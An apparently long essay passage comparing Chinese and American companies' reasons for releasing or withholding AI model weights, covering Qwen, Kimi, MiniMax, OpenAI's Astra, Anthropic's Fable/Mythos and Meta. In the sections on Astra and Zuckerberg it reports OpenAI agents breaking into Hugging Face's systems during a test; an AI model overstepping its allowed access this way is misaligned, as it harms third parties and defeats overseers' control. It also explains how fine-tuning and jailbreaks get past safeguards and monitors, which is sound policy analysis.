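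In March 2026 Yang gave an explanation that counters his 2024 argument. He said in a China Daily article on the BCCCI website that as large models approach the same level of performance, the advantage shifts from algorithms to infrastructure. If so, a company has less to protect by keeping its weights private. However, he had told a conference in Beijing that January that models, unlike electricity, are not interchangeable, because different models produce different tokens. If customers prefer a model for its own qualities, its weights may still be worth keeping private.

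The release of Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with Yang's earlier view, because the model was not worthless. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, and called K3 the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The licence's condition on large hosts suggests that Moonshot had not entirely abandoned Yang's earlier view, and its shortage of computing power that month gave it a practical reason to release the weights.

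### Qwen as the Android of AI

Alibaba has published Qwen models since August 2023. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the best-known version of the commercial argument for releasing weights at the company's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. Wu wants Qwen to be the "Android" of the AI era. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) translates the speech in full.

Wu bases his argument on a prediction that large models will replace today's operating systems. He expects people to write software in ordinary language, and programs called agents to do the work of today's applications. He also expects the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Wu compared today's use of models through APIs to the mainframe age, when everybody had a terminal connected to one shared computer. He thinks models will soon run on every kind of device and keep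 a lasting memory of their users. He therefore expects open models to spread to far more uses than closed ones, because developers can put them wherever they like.

Wu also predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms worldwide will be able to supply the computing power for all these agents. Alibaba intends to own one and is spending 380 billion yuan on infrastructure over three years. Xiao describes this as a two-track strategy that combines an open Qwen with the cloud business. Alibaba gives the model away to create demand for cloud services, which it charges for.

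Android is a good precedent for the first half of this. Google lets phone makers use Android's core code for free, and Android became the most widely used phone system in the world. Google makes its money from search and its app store, and phone makers must accept Google's conditions to include the store. Alibaba has no such control over Qwen's users. An American company can download a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, run it on Amazon's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing. In China, phone makers use Android's free code without Google's store or other services, so Google earns little from hundreds of millions of Android phones there.

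Switching models is also easier. An Android app needs substantial changes to work on an iPhone, but an agent that sends instructions in plain Chinese or English can often send them to a different model the same afternoon, though it may need some adjustment. And a model that runs on the customer's own phone or laptop, as Wu predicts many will, does not need Alibaba's cloud for that work. The comparison with Android alone gives no reason to expect that enough of Qwen's users will become paying cloud customers.

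Wu's argument doesn't require Alibaba to release its best model. Developers need a range of models that are good, cheap and likely to last, and Alibaba had released more than 300 by the time of the speech. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba said in April 2025 that all its Qwen3 models were open. On the same day in September that Wu promised openness, Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable model up to then, and offered it through Alibaba Cloud's API and a chat website instead of releasing its weights. The two decisions are consistent if Alibaba releases models to bring developers to its cloud. Alibaba later promised to release its largest Qwen3.8 model, which goes further than Wu's argument requires.

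Yang described a different kind of ecosystem in a speech in Beijing on 25 March 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he argued that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a standard against which hardware makers prove that their products have improved. A chip maker can't run a closed model on a new chip without the owner's help, but it can download Kimi. If it then tunes the chip to run Kimi well, Moonshot benefits without paying for the work. The model has to be popular and typical of what customers run, so an obsolete one wouldn't serve this purpose.

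Companies that build products on a model are more demanding. Fortune (2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its top products on Kimi K2.5. Such a company competes with products built on Claude and GPT, so it wants the strongest weights it can get and would have little use for a model that Moonshot considered too weak to sell.

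### Reputation and better models

MiniMax was known for its consumer apps before 2025, and Yan wanted it to be known for technology. "Building a technology brand is essential", he said, because technological change drives the industry more than anything else. A weak model would do little for that reputation, but MiniMax could choose which of its strengths to show. In January 2025 it introduced four models and openly released the two that read text and images, but not the speech and video generators.

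When it published the weights, MiniMax (2025) said it hoped to inspire research on long texts. It also expected that releasing models would push its staff to innovate and keep up the quality of their work.

MiniMax's hope about research rested on an unusual design. In an ordinary language model, a mechanism called attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. MiniMax replaced the mechanism in seven of every eight layers with a version whose work only about doubles. The model could then read up to four million tokens at once. Others had tried the idea, but MiniMax believed it was the first to use it in a commercial model of this size, with 456 billion parameters. A university could rebuild a small version from the technical paper, but it could hardly afford to train the full model to see how the design behaves at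 that scale. Releasing weights for this reason therefore means releasing the full model, although it need not be the company's best at everything.

The expectation about staff holds only if the company releases the model they are working on. Engineers have a reason to be careful with a model they know strangers will inspect, but much less reason if management plans to release an older model and keep the current one private.

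Founders also disagree about whether open or closed models attract talented people. Li said in 2024 that closed models do, because they earn the money to pay those people, while Liang says openness attracts them. Yan told Global Times that talent is the industry's biggest barrier, but the solution he gave in that interview was to organise the company well.

Outside users can help improve an open model even if they never touch its weights. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, gave an example at the January 2026 conference in Beijing, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). When users asked Qwen's image editor to remove a person from a picture, it also moved everything else slightly, so the new picture no longer lined up with the old one. Lin said his team would never have thought of this problem on its own, and the team made it the main thing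 to fix in the next version.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a similar story about GLM-4.5, which the company released in July 2025. Users asked it to program a version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a one-sentence prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many real programming environments and trained the model in them.

These stories qualify Li's remark about firewood, because outsiders do find faults in released models, even though they don't correct the weights. But people who pay to use a closed model also find faults, and its developer can see their requests. Release helps most when it brings in people who would not otherwise have used the model, and a second-best model can do that too.

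### AI for people with less money

Lin gave the most concrete argument for access of anyone at these companies when he described how Qwen came to release its small models. He said much of it happened by chance. In 2023 his team had a 1.8-billion-parameter model that it used only for internal experiments. A younger colleague suggested publishing it. Lin objected that it was almost unusable, and the colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students could not afford to experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version and could graduate on time if they had the smaller one.

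A student needs 14 gigabytes of memory to load the larger model at two bytes per parameter, a common precision for research, and 3.6 to load the smaller one. Training either model takes several times as much memory. Phone makers then asked for a model between the two in size. Even at half a byte per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory, and one with 3 or 4 billion takes up 1.5 to 2.

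Qwen's language support came about in the same way. Lin asked some Korean developers why they had not built on Qwen, and they said it did not understand any Korean. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu support because they had no large model they could use. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, but Lin said African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect.

Other leaders speak more broadly of widening access to AI. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, said in 2025 that the company wanted to help developers and businesses of all sizes (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025). Fei Tianqi, a Gartner analyst, said that the share of Chinese companies using generative AI rose from 8% to 43% in a year and that open models had made it easier for smaller firms to start. Prices were also falling over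 that period, so open release can explain only part of the increase. Yan describes AGI as infrastructure for all humanity. Mars Xue, a vice-president of MiniMax, told the Shanghai Forum that the company wanted to share intelligence with everyone (Xue, 2026).

Much of this is about price, which is separate from whether the weights are open. When Yan explained why developers around the world had adopted MiniMax's M2, he pointed out that it cost a tenth as much as the top models. A company that kept its weights closed could charge the same price. Fortune (2026) noted when K3 came out that free weights still cost money to run.

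Weights matter more to users whom no provider serves, such as a student who wants to study how a model works internally or a developer adding a language that Alibaba does not yet support. A small model is usually better for them than the flagship, which they could not run. Of all the reasons for releasing weights, helping these users is the weakest reason for a company to publish its strongest model.

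### A Chinese contribution to the world

Yang now presents open models as something that China gives other countries. In a People's Daily article based on an interview, he wrote that Moonshot aims to offer accessible AI to the world and to "contribute greater Chinese insights and strength" to innovation. He told China Daily in March 2026 that China's willingness to share models could speed up innovation everywhere and give the country "a distinct edge over more closed ecosystems".

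He sounded quite different in February 2024, when Tencent News asked whether he wanted to build the Chinese OpenAI. "We don't want to do 'China's' anything," he said. He argued that AGI would be global and that no company could survive for long in one protected market. A company can consistently aim at the whole world and be proud of where it comes from. But the later statements appeared in state newspapers, where a founder has good reason to mention the nation, so they are better evidence of how Moonshot wants officials and the public to see it than of why it releases weights.

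State television presents Qwen in the same terms. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, the host introduced it as the model that Airbnb relies on, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has praised on earnings calls and that Singapore's national AI programme has moved towards. In all three examples, foreigners use or admire a Chinese model. A good, inexpensive model can attract such users even if it isn't its maker's best.

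Tang told the January 2026 conference, which Zhipu had co-hosted, that the gap between China and the United States might still be widening, because most American models are closed. He said the success of Chinese open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States. "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good," he said. Lin, on the same stage, estimated a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that very optimistic.

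Tang was pointing out that a ranking of open models leaves out most of the strongest competitors. He was not arguing against release, and Zhipu has continued to publish weights. His remark does not settle whether Zhipu felt forced to be open, as Liang said a few months later, but it shows that he was less enthusiastic about openness than Liang is.

### What a closed company could reply

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, made two observations at the same conference that support keeping weights closed, although he was not talking about weights. One was that in consumer products such as ChatGPT and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, the model and the product are closely tied together and improve together. That is a plausible reason for ByteDance to keep its main model closed, since outside developers could contribute little to such a product and competitors could copy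 the model, which is half of it.

He also said that, in his experience, businesses want the strongest model and American ones will pay for it. He imagined an employee with ten tasks a day. A very good model does eight or nine of them correctly, and a weaker one does five or six. With the weaker model, the employee doesn't know which five or six are correct and has to check everything. This is why many Americans pay $200 a month for the best model instead of $50 or $20 for a slightly worse one.

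If Yao is right, a company that sells to businesses can safely release its second-best model, because its customers will still pay for the best, but it has the most to lose by releasing the best one. Releasing a weaker model is riskier for ByteDance, which runs the chatbot Doubao. Yao thinks most people don't need a very strong model in a chatbot most of the time, so even a weaker release might give a competitor all it needed. Tencent's failure to take all of DeepSeek's users suggests that this danger may be small in practice.

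## The American case for keeping weights closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cite danger as a reason for withholding their weights, while Chinese founders say little about danger when explaining why they release theirs. OpenAI first gave this reason in 2019, for a model that an ordinary laptop can now run. By September 2026 the company had a model that could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without help. Since 2020 OpenAI has also said that it needs the income from selling access, so it is hard to tell how much of its decision to withhold weights is due to danger.

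### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the claim that a capable enough model could help people do harm on a very large scale. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" for people who wanted to carry out a biological attack. He was extrapolating from the models of the time, which he did not think could do this yet. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his testimony.

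A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see how people use it and stop misuse. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had found and disrupted hackers working for foreign states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing.

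Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a user can leave them out. Others are part of the model, but fine-tuning can undo them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the same Senate hearing that a model might cost $100 million to train but very little to adapt to a new task, even a harmful one. OpenAI therefore recommended that a developer test an open model after fine-tuning it in the ways an attacker might.

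Release is also irreversible, so the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A company that withholds a harmless model can publish it later, while a company that publishes a dangerous one can do nothing about the copies. Suppose that a year's wait would show for certain whether a model is dangerous. Waiting costs a year of the benefits of release, B, and avoids a harm H that has probability p. It is worth waiting if

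p × H > B.

With a 1% chance of harm, the company should wait if the harm would be more than a hundred times the year's benefits. It can therefore have good reason to keep the weights closed for now even if it believes the model is almost certainly safe.

This argument supports keeping only the most capable models on servers that their developers control. OpenAI told the NTIA that the difference in safeguards had "limited consequences" at the time, because even its best models were not especially risky. The argument also assumes that safeguards on hosted models work, that nobody steals the weights, and that attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. The last assumption has become harder to defend as open models have improved, and evidence on how much danger a release adds is directly relevant to it.

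### The 2016 email and GPT-2

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, expected the company to become less open almost from the start. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Elon Musk a link to a blog essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever explained to Musk that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If that could happen, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court cases, has the exchange.

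Ilya Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat. Liang Wenfeng also says that openness attracts talented people, but he considers this a lasting reason to publish.

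Sutskever was worried that someone would build a dangerous system from published research. The later argument is mostly about someone using a finished model, which is a reason to withhold weights but not necessarily methods. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email when Musk sued it for abandoning its mission, and pointed out that Musk had answered "Yup". The email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had a safety reason for closing long before they had a product to protect, and it shows that their early openness was partly a way to hire people.

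OpenAI first acted on this kind of reasoning in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Sutskever and Amodei, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the weights "due to our concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It published a version 8% of the size instead. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model and said it hoped to give people time to discuss the implications.

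In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model and looking for signs of harm after each one. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month, one about half the full size in August and the full model in November. Several outside researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during those months, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later decided against it.

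OpenAI's partners meanwhile tested GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07. The full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the half-size version, which people could already download, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it published the full model's weights.

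OpenAI's warning about harm from GPT-2 was a false alarm, but its decision to delay releasing the weights is easier to defend. Outsiders waited nine months for a model that was not very useful, and OpenAI did release the weights when it failed to find the harm it was looking for. But the delay provides little evidence that withholding weights prevents misuse, because there was hardly any misuse to prevent and determined researchers could build the model anyway.

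### Money and rivals

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much more capable model than GPT-2, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could run such large models, so an API would help smaller businesses more than a download would. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

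Money came first on that list. OpenAI answered the suspicion that it was closing its models for profit by saying that profit paid for its mission, including safety work. This is a fair defence of charging for a model, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to keep GPT-3 closed even if the model had been perfectly safe. Danger cannot explain why OpenAI had still not published GPT-3's weights when it wrote to the NTIA in 2024, since people could by then download better models from other companies.

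When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it went further and withheld the model's size, design, training data and methods as well as its weights. Its technical report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …*, reports that he ranked the two reasons the same way when speaking to Fortune.

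In Vincent's Verge interview, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AGI if it was going to be "unbelievably potent", and predicted that within a few years this would be "completely obvious to everyone". The prediction has not held even at OpenAI, which released the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 and has since signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. But OpenAI still keeps its strongest models closed, as Sutskever thought it should.

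Vincent also collected objections from people who wanted to make GPT-4 safer. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that without knowing what was in the training data, people could not tell where the model would fail. Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. That arrangement lets OpenAI choose who examines its work. This may be reasonable when a model is too dangerous to share widely, but Sutskever had just said that danger was not yet the main reason for keeping GPT-4 closed.

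### Amodei's two claims

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He makes two claims about open weights that people often conflate, one about danger and the other about competition.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before public release. He also said that open models were on "a very dangerous path" as they grew, and that once a company released a model in an uncontrolled way, "it is entirely out of your hands", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

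Amodei took a milder tone in a statement published on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. At the time, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His greatest fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought this danger was the same whether or not that government's models were open. He thought open weights did matter to his second fear, which was of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their users' intentions. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help there either, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

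He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", but he gave one reason to expect that they are. A capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Giving everybody the same model would therefore help the attacker more than the defender.

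The same test can have very different results for open and closed models. Suppose a regulator tests two equally capable models, one hosted by its developer and one whose weights are about to be released. The hosted model may pass because its developer's filters and monitoring stop most attacks. The open model has to pass without them, since an attacker would switch them off. Applying the same rule to both could therefore stop the release of any open model above a certain level of capability. Developers of the strongest open models can reasonably see Amodei's proposal as a threat, even though he can truthfully say that he does not want to ban open weights as a category.

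David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the accusation more personal by calling Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2026). He means that Anthropic stirs up fear to get rules that it can easily follow but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. Amodei replied in the July statement that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, from all testing. The exemption answers the complaint about small developers fairly well, but it doesn't help companies such as Moonshot or Meta that want to release open models near the frontier, which are the ones that could take customers from Anthropic.

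Amodei argued that openness hardly matters to competition. In a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called open source "a red herring". Like Robin Li of Baidu, he thought AI models gain less from outside contributors than ordinary software does. Running an open model is also "not free", he said, because inference, the work of producing answers, needs expensive machines and skilled engineers. Cloud services increasingly let customers fine-tune closed models too. When DeepSeek released a model, he said, he asked only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the things that mattered.

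This is a sensible way to judge a rival's model, since a customer who rents one through an API may not know or care whether the weights are public. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic released its own weights. Anthropic would then have to compete on price with hosts that had no training costs to recover. In the same interview, Amodei described an imaginary company that spends $1 billion training a model and earns $2 billion from it the next year. If releasing the weights halved that income, the company would make no profit on the model.

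Anthropic has not released the weights of even its old models. The first Claude models are far weaker than what anyone can download today, so by Amodei's account their weights would be a harmless public good. Anthropic may have commercial reasons to keep them private, such as hiding design choices that it still uses. Those reasons suggest that it would keep most of its weights private whatever the results of the tests.

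### Keeping the weights from thieves

A company that withholds weights it considers too dangerous to release also has to guard them, because a thief could do anything with them that a downloader could. In the same week of July 2023 that Meta released Llama 2, it joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies in promising the White House that they would protect unreleased weights from outside attackers and their own staff.

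Anthropic's commitments go into more detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger security as models become more dangerous. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic brought in a stricter level with more than a hundred security controls. Some actions involving the weights require the approval of two people. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which takes advantage of the size of the file. If a model takes up one terabyte and a thief can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, the theft takes

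1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds,

or more than eleven days. Stealing a one-megabyte document would take one second.

Anthropic designed this level of protection mainly against criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim it would stop the most capable governments. Amodei fears such a government most, and keeping weights closed only partly protects against it. Good security also does not prevent distillation.

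### Hassabis and Gemma

In a February 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, said he supported open science but wanted to know how anyone would stop criminals or rogue states from using a powerful general-purpose model for harm. He said he had not heard a clear answer from people who wanted to release everything.

The same month, Google released the weights of Gemma, a family of small models that then had two or seven billion parameters. It has continued to publish new versions while keeping Gemini, its flagship, on its own servers. This policy fits the argument from danger, since the small models can do less harm. It would also help Google please developers without giving away its main product, so it is unclear from the policy which reason matters more to the company.

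Google's political position is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's worry. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed the letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. If a model is too dangerous for Google to release, a similar model is too dangerous for a rival to release, and keeping Gemini closed would not prevent the harm from the rival's model. Google and OpenAI could answer that no current open model is that dangerous, but they would then need another reason to keep their own models of similar ability closed.

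### Astra

The argument for closed weights had its strongest evidence in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

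Astra scored 100% when OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. These flaws had become public only that summer. Astra did far better on them than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests with experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

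OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them good enough for release. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model itself.

| What OpenAI does with the hosted model | What could happen if users had the weights |
|---|---|
| Trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests | Users could remove the refusals by fine-tuning |
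| Runs classifiers that look for cyber abuse | Users could run the model without them |
| Refuses more requests from high-risk accounts | OpenAI would have no accounts to assess |
| Monitors the model's reasoning and stops unauthorised actions | Users could leave the monitor out |
| Fixes weaknesses that testers find after release | Users could keep the old version |

Refusals alone are not enough even on OpenAI's servers. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be

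1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why the other layers matter. OpenAI can notice a customer who keeps trying and close the account, while somebody with the weights can try as often as they like.

OpenAI's reasoning for releasing Astra rules out open weights for the model, although the announcement did not discuss them. Its rules allow it to deploy a model like Astra only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its safeguards, which anyone who downloaded the weights could remove.

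Hosting a model does not remove the danger that it will cause harm by itself. OpenAI had recently paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The July letter, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development*, warned that closed models are "not inherently safe" and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The Hugging Face incident supports that warning, but it does not show that OpenAI should have published the weights. Anyone could then have run the same model without safeguards and caused a similar incident, and OpenAI could not have paused their work.

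### One model, two products

Anthropic has gone furthest in selling different levels of access to the same model. In April 2026 it gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it launched a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, at first mainly people who defend computer systems and run important infrastructure. Anthropic says that the two are "the same underlying model" but that Mythos has fewer safeguards in some areas.

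When a Fable user asks about certain subjects, such as some kinds of hacking, Anthropic's system sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the system to be cautious and admitted that it would catch some harmless requests, but said it was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. It has kept the two-part arrangement for later versions, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

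The arrangement would fail if people could download the weights. Fable and Mythos differ in what Anthropic's servers allow, so anyone with the weights behind Fable could run them without the restrictions and in effect have Mythos. Releasing the weights only to vetted users would not solve the problem for long, because any of them could share a copy. Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

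A developer could still create tiers by training models that really are different. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep particular knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can leave out. If this works, a company could publish a model without the dangerous part and offer the complete one only on its servers. The company would have to show that users could not cheaply train the missing knowledge back in.

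Anthropic probably lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview from most customers for two months, and OpenAI probably lost sales by delaying Astra. These delays are better evidence that the companies take the danger seriously than their decision to keep weights closed, which also protects their income. But closed weights also leave customers exposed to shutdowns. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious a security flaw was, and the government imposed export controls that forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. The episode proved that a hosted model can be recalled, but it also left every business that relied on Fable without it, whether or not the flaw was relevant to its work.

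## The American case for releasing weights, and Meta's reversal

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, warned about depending on someone else's closed model in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, two years before Fable's shutdown. The letter is the best-known argument for open weights by the head of a large American company. Meta later kept its best models on its own servers. In August 2026 it began releasing weights again, though not those of its strongest model. Nvidia and several American start-ups also support release, so the disagreement is not simply between China and the United States.

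### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published the letter with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He compared closed models to Unix, an operating system that computer companies sold in their own closed versions until the free Linux largely replaced them. He expected Llama to replace closed models in the same way, and to be the industry's most advanced model from 2025.

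Zuckerberg's first argument was that Meta should not depend on a rival's AI model the way it depends on Apple, which decides what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone and takes a cut of some sales. Meta could also have avoided this by building Llama and keeping it private, but he argued that a model used by only one company would fall behind because nobody else would write tools for it or tune chips to run it.

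The first argument therefore depends on the second, which is that outsiders' improvements lower Meta's costs. Meta had already published its server and data-centre designs, and Zuckerberg said it saved billions of dollars when suppliers adopted them as a standard. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would save billions more if openness made its AI spending 10% more efficient. One outside improvement is llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run the first LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Meta now lists it among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. Robin Li and Dario Amodei are right that outsiders cannot correct a model's weights as they would correct code, but outsiders can improve nearly everything around the weights. However, most of these tools work with any open model, so once DeepSeek and Qwen were popular, Meta could benefit from the tools without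 releasing anything.

Zuckerberg's third argument was that Meta lost little by releasing its weights. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model," he wrote, so free weights would not reduce Meta's income the way they would reduce OpenAI's. He also thought competition was so close that Meta would give up little advantage by releasing any one model. The claim about income was mostly true, because Meta relied on advertising. However, Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and TechCrunch reported in 2025, citing a court filing, that Meta took a share of what some hosts earned from Llama.

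On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would cause fewer accidents because many people could examine them. For misuse, he proposed comparing a model with what anyone could quickly find through a search engine, and he expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small bad actors in check. That check works best where defenders can use the same model as attackers, as in cyber defence. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to fight off OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the use of their own models for cyber defence. Running more copies of a model is a much harder way to defend people against a new virus.

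Finally, Zuckerberg argued that open weights would stop a few companies from holding all the power AI brings. He also opposed closing models to keep them from China. He thought Chinese spies could steal the weights anyway, and that closing models would mostly deprive America's allies and smaller companies of them.

### The retreat

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a shorter letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI widely, but wrote that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less.

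Zuckerberg told investors the same day that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never released everything. But he added a reason that was not in the letter, which was that some models were becoming too large for most people to run and releasing those might mainly help competitors. A year earlier, he had told readers not to worry about helping competitors.

Meta released Muse Spark, the reorganised company's first model, in April 2026 and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. Zuckerberg promised open Muse models later. In June Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that Meta had withheld the weights because early in training the model had "triggered some high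 risk areas", particularly biological ones, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

Meta resumed releasing weights on 10 August. It is almost certainly the "major US lab" that Mozilla said in September had gone back to releasing weights. Meta's releases in 2026 alternated between closed and open.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How people can get it |
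|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own services |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's paid API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Paid API and Muse Code, Meta's coding product |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, custom licence |

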